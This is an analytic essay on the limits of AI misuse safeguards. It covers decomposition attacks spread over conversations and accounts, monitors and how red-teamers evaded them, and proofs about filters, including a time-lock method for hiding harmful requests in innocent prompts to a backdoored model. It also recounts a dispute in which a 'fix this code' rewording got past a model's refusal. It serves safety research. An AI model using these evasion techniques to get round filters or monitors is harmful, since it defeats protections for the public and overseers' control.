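Some of the evidence for decomposition doesn't answer this objection. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tested nine recent models on two tasks, a kit for stealing passwords and an improvised incendiary weapon. They presented the same parts of each task in three ways and counted an attempt as successful if it met at least half the items on a checklist. The average success rate was 18.7% when all the parts were in one prompt, 26% when they were spread over one conversation, and 37.4% when each part had its own conversation. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, were not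 meaningfully more vulnerable to the split version. The experiment is good evidence that separating the parts helps an attacker, but experts had divided the tasks beforehand.

Other researchers have had a weak model divide up the task. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) collected 50 biology questions that safety-trained models refuse and weak models get wrong. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly, and the best ordinary jailbreak raised this to 18.7%. The researchers also tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model that did little better than guessing by itself. It broke up each question, put the pieces to GPT-5 and worked out an answer from the replies, getting 50.6% right.

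The small model had been trained, on only 700 examples from harmless subjects, to divide questions better. So a model can learn to divide a question without knowing the answer, or even much about the field. Because the questions were multiple-choice, the score includes some lucky guesses, and choosing from a list is much easier than planning a project.

Decomposition also produces worse results than asking the strong model directly, as Brown and colleagues found when they tried it on questions the model was willing to answer. An attacker who has to work this way therefore gets less out of the model than an honest user does.

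In computer security, the objection looks weaker. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, gave a set of difficult hacking exercises to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and it solved none of them. It solved 37% to 40% when it could hand out pieces of the work to copies of GPT-5.2, none of which knew the whole task. A model can evidently direct work that it cannot do by itself. But it could use a program to check whether it had found the solution, and hacking often gives quick feedback of this kind. Someone trying to grow a pathogen may wait weeks to learn that a step has failed, and may not know which one. I expect the need for expertise to protect against biological misuse for longer than it protects against hacking, though none of these experiments compares the two.

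### Monitoring conversations and accounts

The other reply is that a provider can connect the requests. Monitors catch more misuse when they read more. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared monitors that read only the current message with monitors that read the whole conversation. Isak and Dressman compared monitoring single conversations with monitoring everything a user had done. Brown and colleagues (2026) compared monitoring single conversations with monitoring them alongside similar ones from other accounts.

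| Study | Narrower view | Attacks caught | Wider view | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pramod and colleagues | Current message | 78.4% | Whole conversation | 95.6% |
| Isak and Dressman | One conversation | 44.6% | All of a user's conversations | 75.0% |
| Brown and colleagues | One conversation | 55% | Similar conversations across accounts | 65.8% |

The rows cannot be compared because the attacks and the permitted false-positive rates differ. Pramod and colleagues let their monitors flag up to 10% of harmless conversations. At that rate, nearly all the alarms would be false because of the base-rate problem. A provider might use such a monitor to choose conversations for closer review, but could hardly block people based on its alarms.

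Timing is a problem too. Pramod and colleagues studied AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. They wanted the first alarm to come after the agent had committed to something harmful but before it had finished. Monitors that judged the agent's actions did this in only 33% to 50% of decomposition attacks, mostly because they raised the alarm too early, over harmless preparations. The conversations were synthetic, and the researchers warn that good results on them don't show how well a monitor would work against a deliberate adversary.

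A monitor that follows a user over many conversations needs a rule for what to record. Isak and Dressman have experts list the components of each known attack, such as a fake login page and an email to go with it. Their monitor records which components the model has produced for a user and flags the user when the model has produced enough of the components on one list, whatever the user says they are for. Harmless conversations don't erase anything from the record, so an attacker gains little by adding them. But the monitor can find only attacks that an expert has already broken into components.

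Monitors without such lists are easier to disrupt with harmless questions. In a 2025 study, Brown and colleagues kept each user's 30 most suspicious prompts and had a language model read them together. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, detection improved from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. However, attackers could cause many more false positives by hiding their questions among harmless ones.

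Having a monitor read every conversation doesn't solve this. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) gave a model the full log of all conversations, which was well within what it could read at once. Its detection rate still fell by about half when the attacks were visible only across conversations. The rate fell less for a monitor that kept only the 50 most telling fragments. This was a small test by a researcher at the company Intrinsec AI, with 54 scenarios in each set and one family of models.

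### Several accounts, several providers

A record of each account's activity is of limited use if one person can have several accounts. In their 2026 study, Brown and colleagues split hacking tasks across many accounts. An ordinary monitor caught only about 20% of these attacks, although it caught nearly every attack that was split up within a single conversation.

They then built a monitor that groups similar requests from all accounts as they arrive. When a group looks suspicious, a language model reads the requests together. About 99% of traffic is not noticeably delayed. For the comparison in the table, they counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any part of it. They mixed in 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one and let both monitors wrongly refuse about 1.5% of the harmless ones. With only 10 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught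 81% to 87% of attacks but wrongly refused a somewhat higher share of harmless conversations. A large provider probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, so the monitor could perform worse there than in the table.

Six testers who knew how the monitor worked spent two months attacking it. They found that changing the vocabulary could scatter the pieces of an attack across different groups, and the researchers adjusted the monitor in response. The researchers conclude that this kind of monitoring "helps to catch but does not solve" the problem. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts by details that are harder to obtain in large numbers than user names, such as payment details and devices, but they haven't tested this.

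An attacker who splits a task across several providers is harder to detect than one who uses several accounts with the same provider, because no company sees what its competitors' customers are doing. Isak and Dressman leave this case to future work too, and expect that an attacker who sent each part to the most suitable model would do better than the attackers they tested. Companies could pool their records, but this would considerably reduce their customers' privacy. Even then, they would not see what someone does with an open-weight model on their own computer.

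In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, the leading company's records would have contained only a request for a secure program. Honest programmers make the same request, and the company could not have told from its records which program somebody later sabotaged.

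## The mathematical proofs that no filter catches everything

A filter that sees only one piece of a task can easily miss the whole. Several researchers have tried to prove the stronger claim that a filter must fail even when it reads the entire request. Unlike Mattsson and colleagues' theorem, which was about an adviser who cannot tell attackers from defenders, these proofs are about a filter whose job is to tell their requests apart.

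The proofs that no filter catches everything have reached a wide audience. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presented one as showing that systems like ChatGPT "can never be completely safe". In June 2026 NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, publicised another, by one of its researchers. How much the proofs establish about real chatbots depends on their assumptions, which headlines leave out.

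### What no program can find out about every other program

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can always tell whether another program will finish or run forever. Suppose such a checker existed. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then runs forever if the checker predicts that it will finish, and finishes if the checker predicts that it will run forever. Either prediction would be wrong, so the checker cannot always be right.

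In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost everything that programs do. Rice's theorem says that if some programs show a behaviour and others don't, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it shows that behaviour. Such problems are called undecidable.

The proof relies on Turing's result. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will delete your files. To find out whether a puzzle-solving program with no access to those files ever finishes, you could write a new program that runs the puzzle solver and then deletes the files. The new program deletes the files only if the puzzle solver finishes, so the checker's result would also show whether the puzzle solver finishes. Turing proved that no program can always determine this, so no such checker can exist. The theorem covers only what a program does. Facts about how a program is written, such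 as its size, can be easy to check, as Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*.

Glukhov and colleagues apply Rice's theorem to language models, which can read and write programs. Some filters look for fixed patterns, such as words on a list of slurs, while others try to judge what a text means. A malware filter has to judge meaning, because whether a program is malware depends on what it does. By Rice's theorem, no such filter can be right about every program.

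But they concede that the theorem does not technically apply to real systems, because it assumes unlimited time and memory, whereas prompts, answers and computers are all finite. They argue that it is still hard to verify what real programs do, and give the example of antivirus work, where malware writers try to disguise their programs.

### Codes that only the user can read

Glukhov and colleagues prove a second theorem, which covers finite systems and concerns filters that read only the model's answer. A reader who knows the code can learn as much from an encoded text as from the original, so they require a filter that forbids a text to also forbid every encoded version the user can decode. They assume that the model can apply any code a user describes and that the filter has no access to the user's choice of code. Under these assumptions, the filter must either permit every text or forbid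 every text.

The proof starts with a filter that permits "The train leaves at noon" and forbids a certain line from a recipe for poison. A user could ask for a code that swaps these two sentences. That user would then read the sentence about the train as the line from the recipe, so the filter must forbid the sentence about the train too. The same argument applies to every other text the filter permits.

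This proves less than it seems to, because it counts codes that are useless to an attacker. To describe a code that swaps those two sentences, an attacker must already know the line from the recipe. Without it, an attacker needs a general method, such as moving every letter three places along the alphabet. That usually turns the answer into gibberish, which a filter could block without bothering most users. Glukhov and colleagues also say that the theorem doesn't cover filters that check the prompt and the answer together. Such a filter could detect that the user had asked for a code.

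Their most extreme example is a filter that permits only two answers, such as "yes" and "no". A user can tell the model to convert a forbidden text into the zeros and ones that computers use to store letters, then ask for one digit per conversation, with "yes" for one and "no" for zero. In principle this recovers any text the model could write. But at eight digits per character, a page of 3,000 characters takes 24,000 conversations, and each contains a strange instruction that a filter on prompts might recognise.

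### A gatekeeper for programs

The newest theorem of this kind is about programs that AI agents write and run. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines a gatekeeper who reads each program and decides whether it may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for allowed programs and another for forbidden ones, and every verdict needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle asks whether the two rulebooks together can cover all programs, and tries three simple rules.

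| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every program that complies? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Never let the published report depend on a secret | No | No |
| Answer every customer eventually | No | No |

If a program opens the safe at step 500, a record of those 500 steps proves the violation, but a record of a million steps in which the safe stays shut doesn't prove that it will stay shut at the next one. To check whether a program leaks the secret, the gatekeeper has to compare the reports it publishes when given two different memos. Two reports that agree so far may differ on the next line, and if one is shorter, the program may simply be slow. No finite record can show that every customer will be served, since more may still come, or that one of them will wait forever.

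One of Pérez-Acle's examples uses Goldbach's conjecture, an unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program tries 4, 6, 8 and so on, and opens the safe if it ever finds an exception. Nobody has found one below 4 × 10¹⁸. The program is harmless if and only if the conjecture is true, so a gatekeeper who could certify it as harmless would have settled a famous problem in mathematics.

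For any reliable rulebook, someone can also write a safe program that the rulebook doesn't certify. The program opens the safe if the rulebook certifies it, and otherwise does nothing. A reliable rulebook can't certify this program, because the program would then open the safe. The program therefore does nothing, which makes it safe.

Real systems usually stop a program after a certain time, so the gatekeeper can find the right verdict by running the program in isolation until that limit. No reliable method is much faster, because a program can run the gatekeeper on itself and then do the opposite of what the verdict predicts. Any gatekeeper that answers early is wrong about such a program. Pérez-Acle wrote such programs against eight simple gatekeepers, with eight different time limits. The gatekeeper that ran each program for the full time was always right, and the other seven were always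 wrong.

Programs like these are rare unless someone writes them deliberately. Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. He missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones when he ran the longest programs for eight steps, but none when he ran programs for 128 steps or more. This is reassuring about accidents but is weak evidence about misuse, because an attacker writes such programs deliberately.

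### A filter may err on the side of blocking

Undecidability rules out a procedure that is right on every input, but it leaves room for a filter that blocks everything harmful, as long as the filter may also block some harmless things. According to Pérez-Acle, such a filter needs a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and no program it must refuse. The list may include or omit the remaining safe programs.

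Some software already works this way. The Linux operating system lets users add small programs to its core, but a verifier checks them first. The verifier accepts only programs it can prove safe, so it also rejects some safe ones.

To see how many safe machines such a list can exclude, Pérez-Acle tried a crude one on machines small enough that he could work out whether each one was safe. The list admitted only machines that had no instruction to open the safe. It admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three internal states, but only 47.3% of those with five. A perfect list exists for machines this small, so a better list would have admitted more of the safe ones.

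A complete solution only has to let through the harmless requests that matter to legitimate users. Nobody needs the programs in these proofs, such as one that runs the filter and then does the opposite of what it predicts, or one that tests Goldbach's conjecture to determine whether to open a safe. The theorems would count against a complete solution only if someone also showed that every strict filter must block programs people need, and none of these proofs does that.

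The defender's answer also has limits. A machine can recognise the event "open the safe", but Pérez-Acle says that this event is not a model of harm. Nobody can write an equally clear test for whether an explanation of virus cultivation is dangerous, so a filter can't rely on a proof that such an explanation is safe.

Researchers disagree about how much finiteness helps in general. By Gumbau Mezquita's account, Melo and colleagues argued in 2025 that an AI system can be checked exhaustively if it is finite and certain to halt. He replies that this works only for one fixed system at a time, may take an impossible amount of computation, and fails once the system can modify itself. He is writing about proving a very general AI safe, a much bigger task than filtering prompts. For a filter, the serious problem is the amount of computation, because the prompts of a given length are finite in number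 but too many to ever check.

### An argument from unprovable truths

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that no fixed set of rules can prove every truth of arithmetic. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, tries to extend this result to AI safeguards. He concludes that, whatever policy a developer adopts, some prompts will evade it and make the model give harmful information. The journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026. In its announcement, NIST called Vassilev's result a proof that no fixed set of guardrails is "universally robust".

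He uses a version of Gödel's theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, about the length of the shortest program that prints a given text. A very short program can print a million zeros. Most texts have no such pattern, and the shortest program that prints one of them is about as long as the text itself. Chaitin showed that it is almost never possible to prove this for a particular text. Suppose a checker accepted a proof that every program that prints a certain text is more than a million characters long. You could then write a program that goes through all texts and all possible proofs, and prints the first text for which the checker accepts such a proof. Even with the checker inside it, this program can be much shorter than a million characters. But it prints a text that supposedly needs a longer program, so the checker can never have accepted the proof.

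Vassilev applies this to the set of prompts that a policy blocks. He argues that the set is infinite, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by putting a harmless sentence in front of it. Infinitely many of these prompts must then need long programs to produce them, and by Chaitin's argument the checker can't prove that they do. He infers that some prompts evade the policy.

This last step does not follow. In the preprint's proof, the checker can't prove that every algorithm which outputs the prompt is longer than some number. A filter can block the prompt without proving this. Suppose a policy blocks every prompt that contains the word "bomb". There are infinitely many such prompts, and no checker can prove how complex the most complex ones are, but a filter can find the word in each of them and block them all. A policy that blocks every prompt also satisfies the theorem, and no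 prompt evades it. People could get around the first policy by writing "explosive device", but that is because the policy is crude and has nothing to do with Gödel.

Earlier in the paper, Vassilev gives a more relevant example of a statement to check, that a certain prompt is unacceptable under the policy. To reach his conclusion, he would have to show that some statements of this kind are true but unprovable. Even then, a filter could block every prompt it couldn't clear, so he would also have to show that this would burden honest users too much.

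A second version of the theorem, for models that accept prompts of limited length, has the same gap and another one. If short programs can print every blocked prompt, the statement about program length is false for all of those prompts. Vassilev counts this case as a success because the checker never confirms the statement, but to prove the theorem, he needs a *true* statement that the checker cannot confirm.

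His informal argument is better. He points out that "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could be a question about history or cryptography, or a request for help with a crime. People can phrase a request in endlessly many ways, and a finite set of rules is unlikely to anticipate all of them. Real models also accept such long prompts that nobody could test every one. These are good reasons not to trust a filter merely because it has passed its tests, and they don't depend on an incompleteness theorem.

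Vassilev notes that his proof does not show attackers how to find a prompt that works. He recommends that defenders keep searching for such prompts and updating their rules, because a prompt that beat the old rules may fail against the new ones. NIST similarly urges developers to give up the idea that security is "one and done". A company that finds and fixes weaknesses faster than attackers can use them may be well protected, even if its filter will always have others.

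### Hiding a request inside an innocent one

The cryptographic proof is more rigorous. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers a powerful model behind a filter that reads each prompt. The filter's developers can experiment with the model while they train the filter, but the filter can't look inside the model and must run much faster than the model does. An "innocent prompt generator" is a simple program that writes harmless prompts like those an honest user might send. It must be able to write a great variety of prompts, and the filter must let nearly all of them through, because a filter could otherwise just block everything.

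The attacker hides a harmful request in a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make and slow to solve. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed the standard one in 1996. In a small example, the solver starts with 2 and squares it ten times, replacing each result with its remainder after division by 77. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the solution is 16.

Anyone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can skip most of this work. Squaring 2 ten times raises it to the power 1,024. By Euler's theorem, subtracting (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 from the exponent doesn't change the remainder. Subtracting 60 repeatedly from 1,024 leaves 4, so the solution is 2⁴, or 16.

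In this example you would soon notice that the numbers repeat. Cryptographers believe that when the number is hundreds of digits long, there is no shortcut for someone who doesn't know its two factors. Extra computers don't help, because each squaring depends on the result of the one before. But the person who made the puzzle chose the factors, so they can work out the solution almost at once.

The attacker uses the puzzle's solution as a key to encrypt the harmful request. With some extra processing, the puzzle and the encrypted request together look like a random string of zeros and ones. The attacker must then turn this string into a normal sentence. A language model writes by choosing words at random, with some more likely than others, and Ball and colleagues use the string as the source of that randomness.

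Suppose every innocent prompt begins with "Please" or "Could you", continues with "suggest" or "recommend", and ends with "a film" or "a novel". If 0 stands for the first option at each step and 1 for the second, 101 gives "Could you suggest a novel". Anyone who knows the system can recover 101 from the sentence, but it looks like an honest request to everyone else because the digits look random.

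Real word choices rarely have such even odds. If a word has a 1 in 4 chance, the generator needs two digits to decide, and uses the word for only one of the four combinations. If a different word appears, any of the other three combinations could have produced it. The method carries this uncertainty over to the next word so that the model can later recover the whole string.

The model behind the filter is constructed for the proof. It extracts the digits from every prompt, solves the puzzle and tries to decrypt a request. If it finds one, it complies. Otherwise it answers the visible prompt as usual, so honest users notice no difference. The filter doesn't have enough time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't distinguish the attacker's prompts from innocent ones.

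Ball and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 of their preprint that, if time-lock puzzles exist, then for any generator of innocent prompts with enough variety, there is a model and a way of writing harmful prompts for it that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from the generator's prompts. They also show that requests can get past much stronger filters if the model cooperates with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key. In some cases, a filter that rewrites prompts also fails, because the hidden message survives the changes.

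### A model and a measure of harm made for the proof

Theorem 1 proves that such a model *exists*, but not that ChatGPT or Claude is one. *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture that Gluch gave at MIT, explains that the theorem does not show that a fixed, honestly trained model can be jailbroken. An ordinary model has no routine for extracting digits from a question about novels, solving a puzzle with those digits as input and obeying the result, so somebody would have to build one in.

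Ball and colleagues admit that their model is contrived, but they think it matters anyway. Software weaknesses that once looked artificial have led to real losses, such as the theft of more than $60 million in a 2016 attack on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. The revised version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), adds that an outside body may want to impose a filter on models it can't inspect. Such a filter would have to work for any model, so a single exception is enough to rule it out. This is a good argument for a regulator who distrusts a developer, but it matters less to a company filtering its own model, because the company knows how it trained the model and can look inside.

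The preprint's Theorem 4 (Theorem 2 in the revised version) concerns filters that read the answer, including those that use more computing power than the model. According to the theorem, for every model there is a similar model and a measure of harm such that no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful answers from the first model's harmless ones. The measure also has to be constructed for the proof. It extracts the hidden puzzle from an answer, solves it, and classifies the answer as harmful if the puzzle hid something harmful. Solving the puzzle takes too long for any efficient filter.

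So the theorem covers answers whose harm nobody can recognise without an enormous amount of computation. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Their example of a hard case is a complicated business plan that saves money by quietly excluding certain kinds of customer. Instructions for a weapon are different, because the attacker has to be able to follow them. A filter may still miss such instructions for reasons the theorem does not cover.

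In the revised abstract, Ball and colleagues claim less about prompt filters than they did in the original. They write that the difficulty arises when there is a "computational asymmetry" between the filter and the model, meaning that the model has much more computing power. This condition was already part of Theorem 1, but a reader of the first abstract could easily have missed it. Their new conclusion, that developers must invest at least as much in safety as in capability, is still very broad and does not follow from the proof. They have proved that a much weaker filter can fail with some model, which doesn't mean that every model needs a filter with as much computing power as its own.

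### The safeguards that the cryptographic proof leaves alone

The proof does not apply to safeguards inside the model. A model has to decode a hidden request before it can obey it, and a model that had learned to refuse such requests could refuse at that point. Developers can also monitor a model's internal activity while it works.

The proof also does not apply to a filter as powerful as the model. Marinov and Fitzgerald report two reasons for leaving such filters aside: you could use the filter in place of the model if you trusted it, and you would have to make it safe too if you didn't. But a filter only has to output yes or no. A developer could train a copy of the model to do only that, and the copy could not replace the original. The theorem does not show that such a filter must fail, though it could still make mistakes and running both would be expensive.

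Researchers have since used the same idea in practice. They hid requests in codes that a model can decode but a small filter cannot, and some of these attacks also got past the model's own training to refuse.

Cryptographers have also proved encouraging results. Marinov and Fitzgerald describe one from 2020, by Shafi Goldwasser (also one of Ball's co-authors) and other researchers, about classifiers that may answer "I don't know". Given a new input, the classifier searches for two rules that both fit all its training examples but classify the input differently. If it finds such a pair, it answers "I don't know". With enough examples, and if the correct rule is among those it considers, it will rarely give that answer on ordinary inputs and rarely be wrong on hostile ones.

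This would not stop the time-lock attack, because the attacker's prompts are so similar to honest ones that a classifier could not decline to judge them without also declining to judge honest prompts. But the result shows that a defender can sometimes have a guarantee even when an opponent is free to choose the inputs.

### Whether a bypass exists and what it costs to find

The cryptographic proof is a good reason to give up on guardrails if the goal is to guarantee that a filter will work with any model. But a developer doesn't need that guarantee to protect one particular model, and proving that a bypass exists doesn't show how much effort an attacker would need to find it.

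Suppose each attempt to get past a filter costs an attacker 10 cents in time and fees. If 1 attempt in 100 succeeds, the attacker will spend about $10 on average before one works. With a filter that lets through 1 attempt in 10 million, the average is about $1 million. A theorem that a bypass exists is true of both filters, even though the first would hardly slow anyone down and the second would stop most criminals. Neither is a complete solution, because a rich and patient attacker could still get through.

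A password, for example, can protect an account even though anybody could type the right string by luck. If the password consists of 12 random characters from an ordinary keyboard, a computer that tries a billion combinations a second needs about 15 million years to go through them all.

The time-lock proof itself depends on this difference. A filter with enough time would solve every puzzle in it, so the attacker is safe only because the filter can't run the computation for long enough. A filter may also be able to protect itself this way, if getting past it takes more computation than attackers can do.

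However, the comparison with passwords makes filters look more secure than they are. Cryptographers have good reasons to believe that there is no quick way to guess a random password, but nobody has comparable reasons to believe that a language filter is hard to bypass. Attackers can also learn from failed attempts to get past a filter and try something closer next time. Once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, other attackers can use it with almost no effort until the developer fixes it. No theorem establishes how much effort it takes to bypass a real filter, so people have to measure it by attacking the filter.

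## The demand for guardrails that cannot be bypassed: the Claude Fable 5 dispute

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon got past the filters on Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5, and the US government responded with an order that took the model offline worldwide. Anthropic had never claimed that the filters were perfect. The dispute was over whether a company may sell such a capable model without perfect filters.

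### Three weeks in June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was available to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it to defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable's safeguards were meant to keep the public from using that ability.

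A week earlier, the Trump administration had issued an executive order on testing the most advanced models before release. But compliance was voluntary, and the order deliberately avoided a licensing system (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). When the administration wanted to restrict Fable, it used export controls instead.

It acted after learning of a report by the Amazon researchers. Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Kahn (2026) writes in *‘Fix this code’* that it remains unclear why Amazon tested Fable's safeguards or when it first told Anthropic about the problem. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the problem with the White House by phone.

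At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality right away, so it switched off both models for everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House had given it 90 minutes to comply. Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, says in Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* that the government's real goal was to block use by everyone, Americans included.

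On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new filter, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also says testers from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tried the old and new safeguards and agreed they are "extraordinarily strong".

### The case for withdrawing the model

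David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the administration's side on X on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way through the guardrails that separate Fable from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. Sacks wrote that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" imposed controls only after he declined. He added that it wanted to lift them as soon as Anthropic had fixed the bypass.

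Sacks said he believed this after talking to people inside and outside government, so it is a second-hand account from one side. In its June statements, Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied that the administration made this request.

Sacks's argument doesn't depend on who said what. He wrote that Anthropic had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, and that a bypass letting people operate a cyberweapon must therefore be serious. Fable and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so only the safeguards keep the public from using its dangerous abilities. Outside tests support the claim that these abilities are formidable. Kahn notes that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks that the UK's AI Security Institute uses to test hacking ability. A government that learns of one bypass can't immediately tell how much access it gives, and may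 reasonably want the model offline while it finds out.

Some unnamed officials went further in complaints to Axios, which The Decoder relayed in *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. They accused Anthropic of ignoring the executive order by releasing Fable before the government had set up the office that could have approved it, and one accused the company of knowing that a jailbreak could occur. The second complaint makes sense only if a developer should not release a model that anyone might jailbreak. The Decoder concluded that the government might be demanding "unhackable" models, which nobody knows how to build.

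Sacks's published demand was more modest, asking Anthropic to fix one vulnerability. The government also eventually accepted an imperfect fix, a new filter that still lets the technique through in a small fraction of cases.

The White House may have had another reason to act. According to Tom's Hardware, the news site Semafor cited one unnamed source as saying that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. If the suspicion was an important reason for acting, better guardrails on Fable would not have addressed it.

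### What the bypass gave away

Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the directive, that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably not possible at present for any developer. The company had aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and to catch the rest by monitoring. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of testing. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially stop across the industry.

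By 30 June it was making a stronger claim, that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust. It says it had also written this at the launch. The record of broken safeguards supports the first claim much better than the second, which is about what engineers could ever achieve.

Anthropic also argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and all eight models Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do this too.

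The first statement described only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and did not mention the demonstration. Anthropic later called everything in the report routine defensive work. That is a generous description of the demonstration, because the company's rules, published in July, list exploit development among the tasks Fable should block. The result may still have been harmless, because an attacker could have got the same result from Haiku.

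Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounty programme, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and described it in her firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers took open-source code with known vulnerabilities, and new code in which they had planted some, and asked Fable to "review the code for security issues". It refused. They then asked it to "fix this code", and it did. After several manual steps, they had scripts that tested the fixes. Moussouris does not consider this a bypass, because defenders find, fix and test vulnerabilities every day.

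She seems to be the only outside expert who had read the report, so much depends on her description. Anthropic chose her, but she says in an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026) that the company isn't paying her. The administration distrusted her on political grounds. An unnamed source told Axios that it regarded her as a "radical Democrat", and that Anthropic's choice of her may have helped to bring about the controls.

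More than 125 security specialists, including the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, signed an open letter asking the government to lift them. According to SC Media, they argued that Anthropic's models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't read the report, so their letter isn't good evidence about what Amazon found, though it is good evidence about what other models can do and what defenders need.

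Some of the critics' claims were too strong. Moussouris wrote that the controls did "nothing to impede attackers", because they could use foreign and open-weight models instead. But she also expected many of those models to match Fable and Mythos "within months", which implies they had not caught up yet.

### Why "fix this code" is hard to refuse

Suppose an online shop shows an order to anyone who types the order number into the address bar. A programmer asks a model to fix the code and gets back a version with one extra line, which checks that the order belongs to the person asking for it. The model had to find the flaw to fix it, and anyone who compares the two versions can see from the added line that the old one let customers read each other's orders.

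The programmer will also want to check that the repair works. The obvious test is a script that logs in as one customer and asks for another customer's order. If the repair works, the script gets nothing, but somebody could use the same script to attack a shop that hasn't installed the repair.

So a developer can't allow repairs and forbid the discovery of flaws. Anthropic explained in July that it doesn't try to. It sorts requests into four categories, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as debugging, and vulnerabilities come under three of them:

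- Fixing a simple or already identified vulnerability is benign.
- Finding one that other models or tools can also find is "low-risk dual use", which Fable often allows.
- Finding one that other widely available models would miss is "high-risk dual use", which Fable should block.

This ranking of the danger is sensible but hard to apply to a request. "Fix this code" could belong to any of the three, depending on what is wrong with the code. The user may not know what is wrong, and the filter may not be able to work it out because it is a smaller system than the model. A filter that reads the answer can at least identify which flaw the model found, but it must still estimate whether other models would have found it.

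Fable's original safeguards responded largely to wording, so Fable refused a request for a review but agreed to a request for a repair. Linder and colleagues propose grading requests by what they accomplish. Under that framework, Fable should have treated the two prompts in much the same way.

### The safety margin

Anthropic deals with this uncertainty by deliberately blocking requests that are probably harmless. It calls them the "safety margin". It sets its classifiers' threshold for blocking low, so a request has to look clearly safe to get through. Fable launched with a larger margin than any earlier Anthropic model.

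The margin works like a fence set back from a cliff edge, where someone who climbs over has broken a rule but isn't yet in danger. A minor jailbreak may only unlock requests in the margin, which Anthropic would have been willing to answer if it could have been sure they were safe. More serious jailbreaks, whether narrow or universal, unlock the dangerous requests beyond it. Anthropic classes Amazon's technique, and every other Fable jailbreak reported by 30 June, as minor.

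People outside the company can't see where requests become dangerous. When a model refuses a request and then grants a reworded version, it looks the same to them whether the request was dangerous or was only refused as a precaution. A larger safety margin reduces the chance of a serious failure but gives people more opportunities to find something that looks like one.

Anthropic admits that the new filter flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but its announcement doesn't say how many more. Moussouris had predicted that Anthropic could not "meaningfully" fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. If the 99% figure is right, Anthropic did block the particular technique, but she was right that the attempt would weaken the model for defenders. She adds in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that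 most of the organisations that need help will never qualify for Mythos. She wants to abolish only the guardrails that are most likely to obstruct defenders or that use a great deal of computing power.

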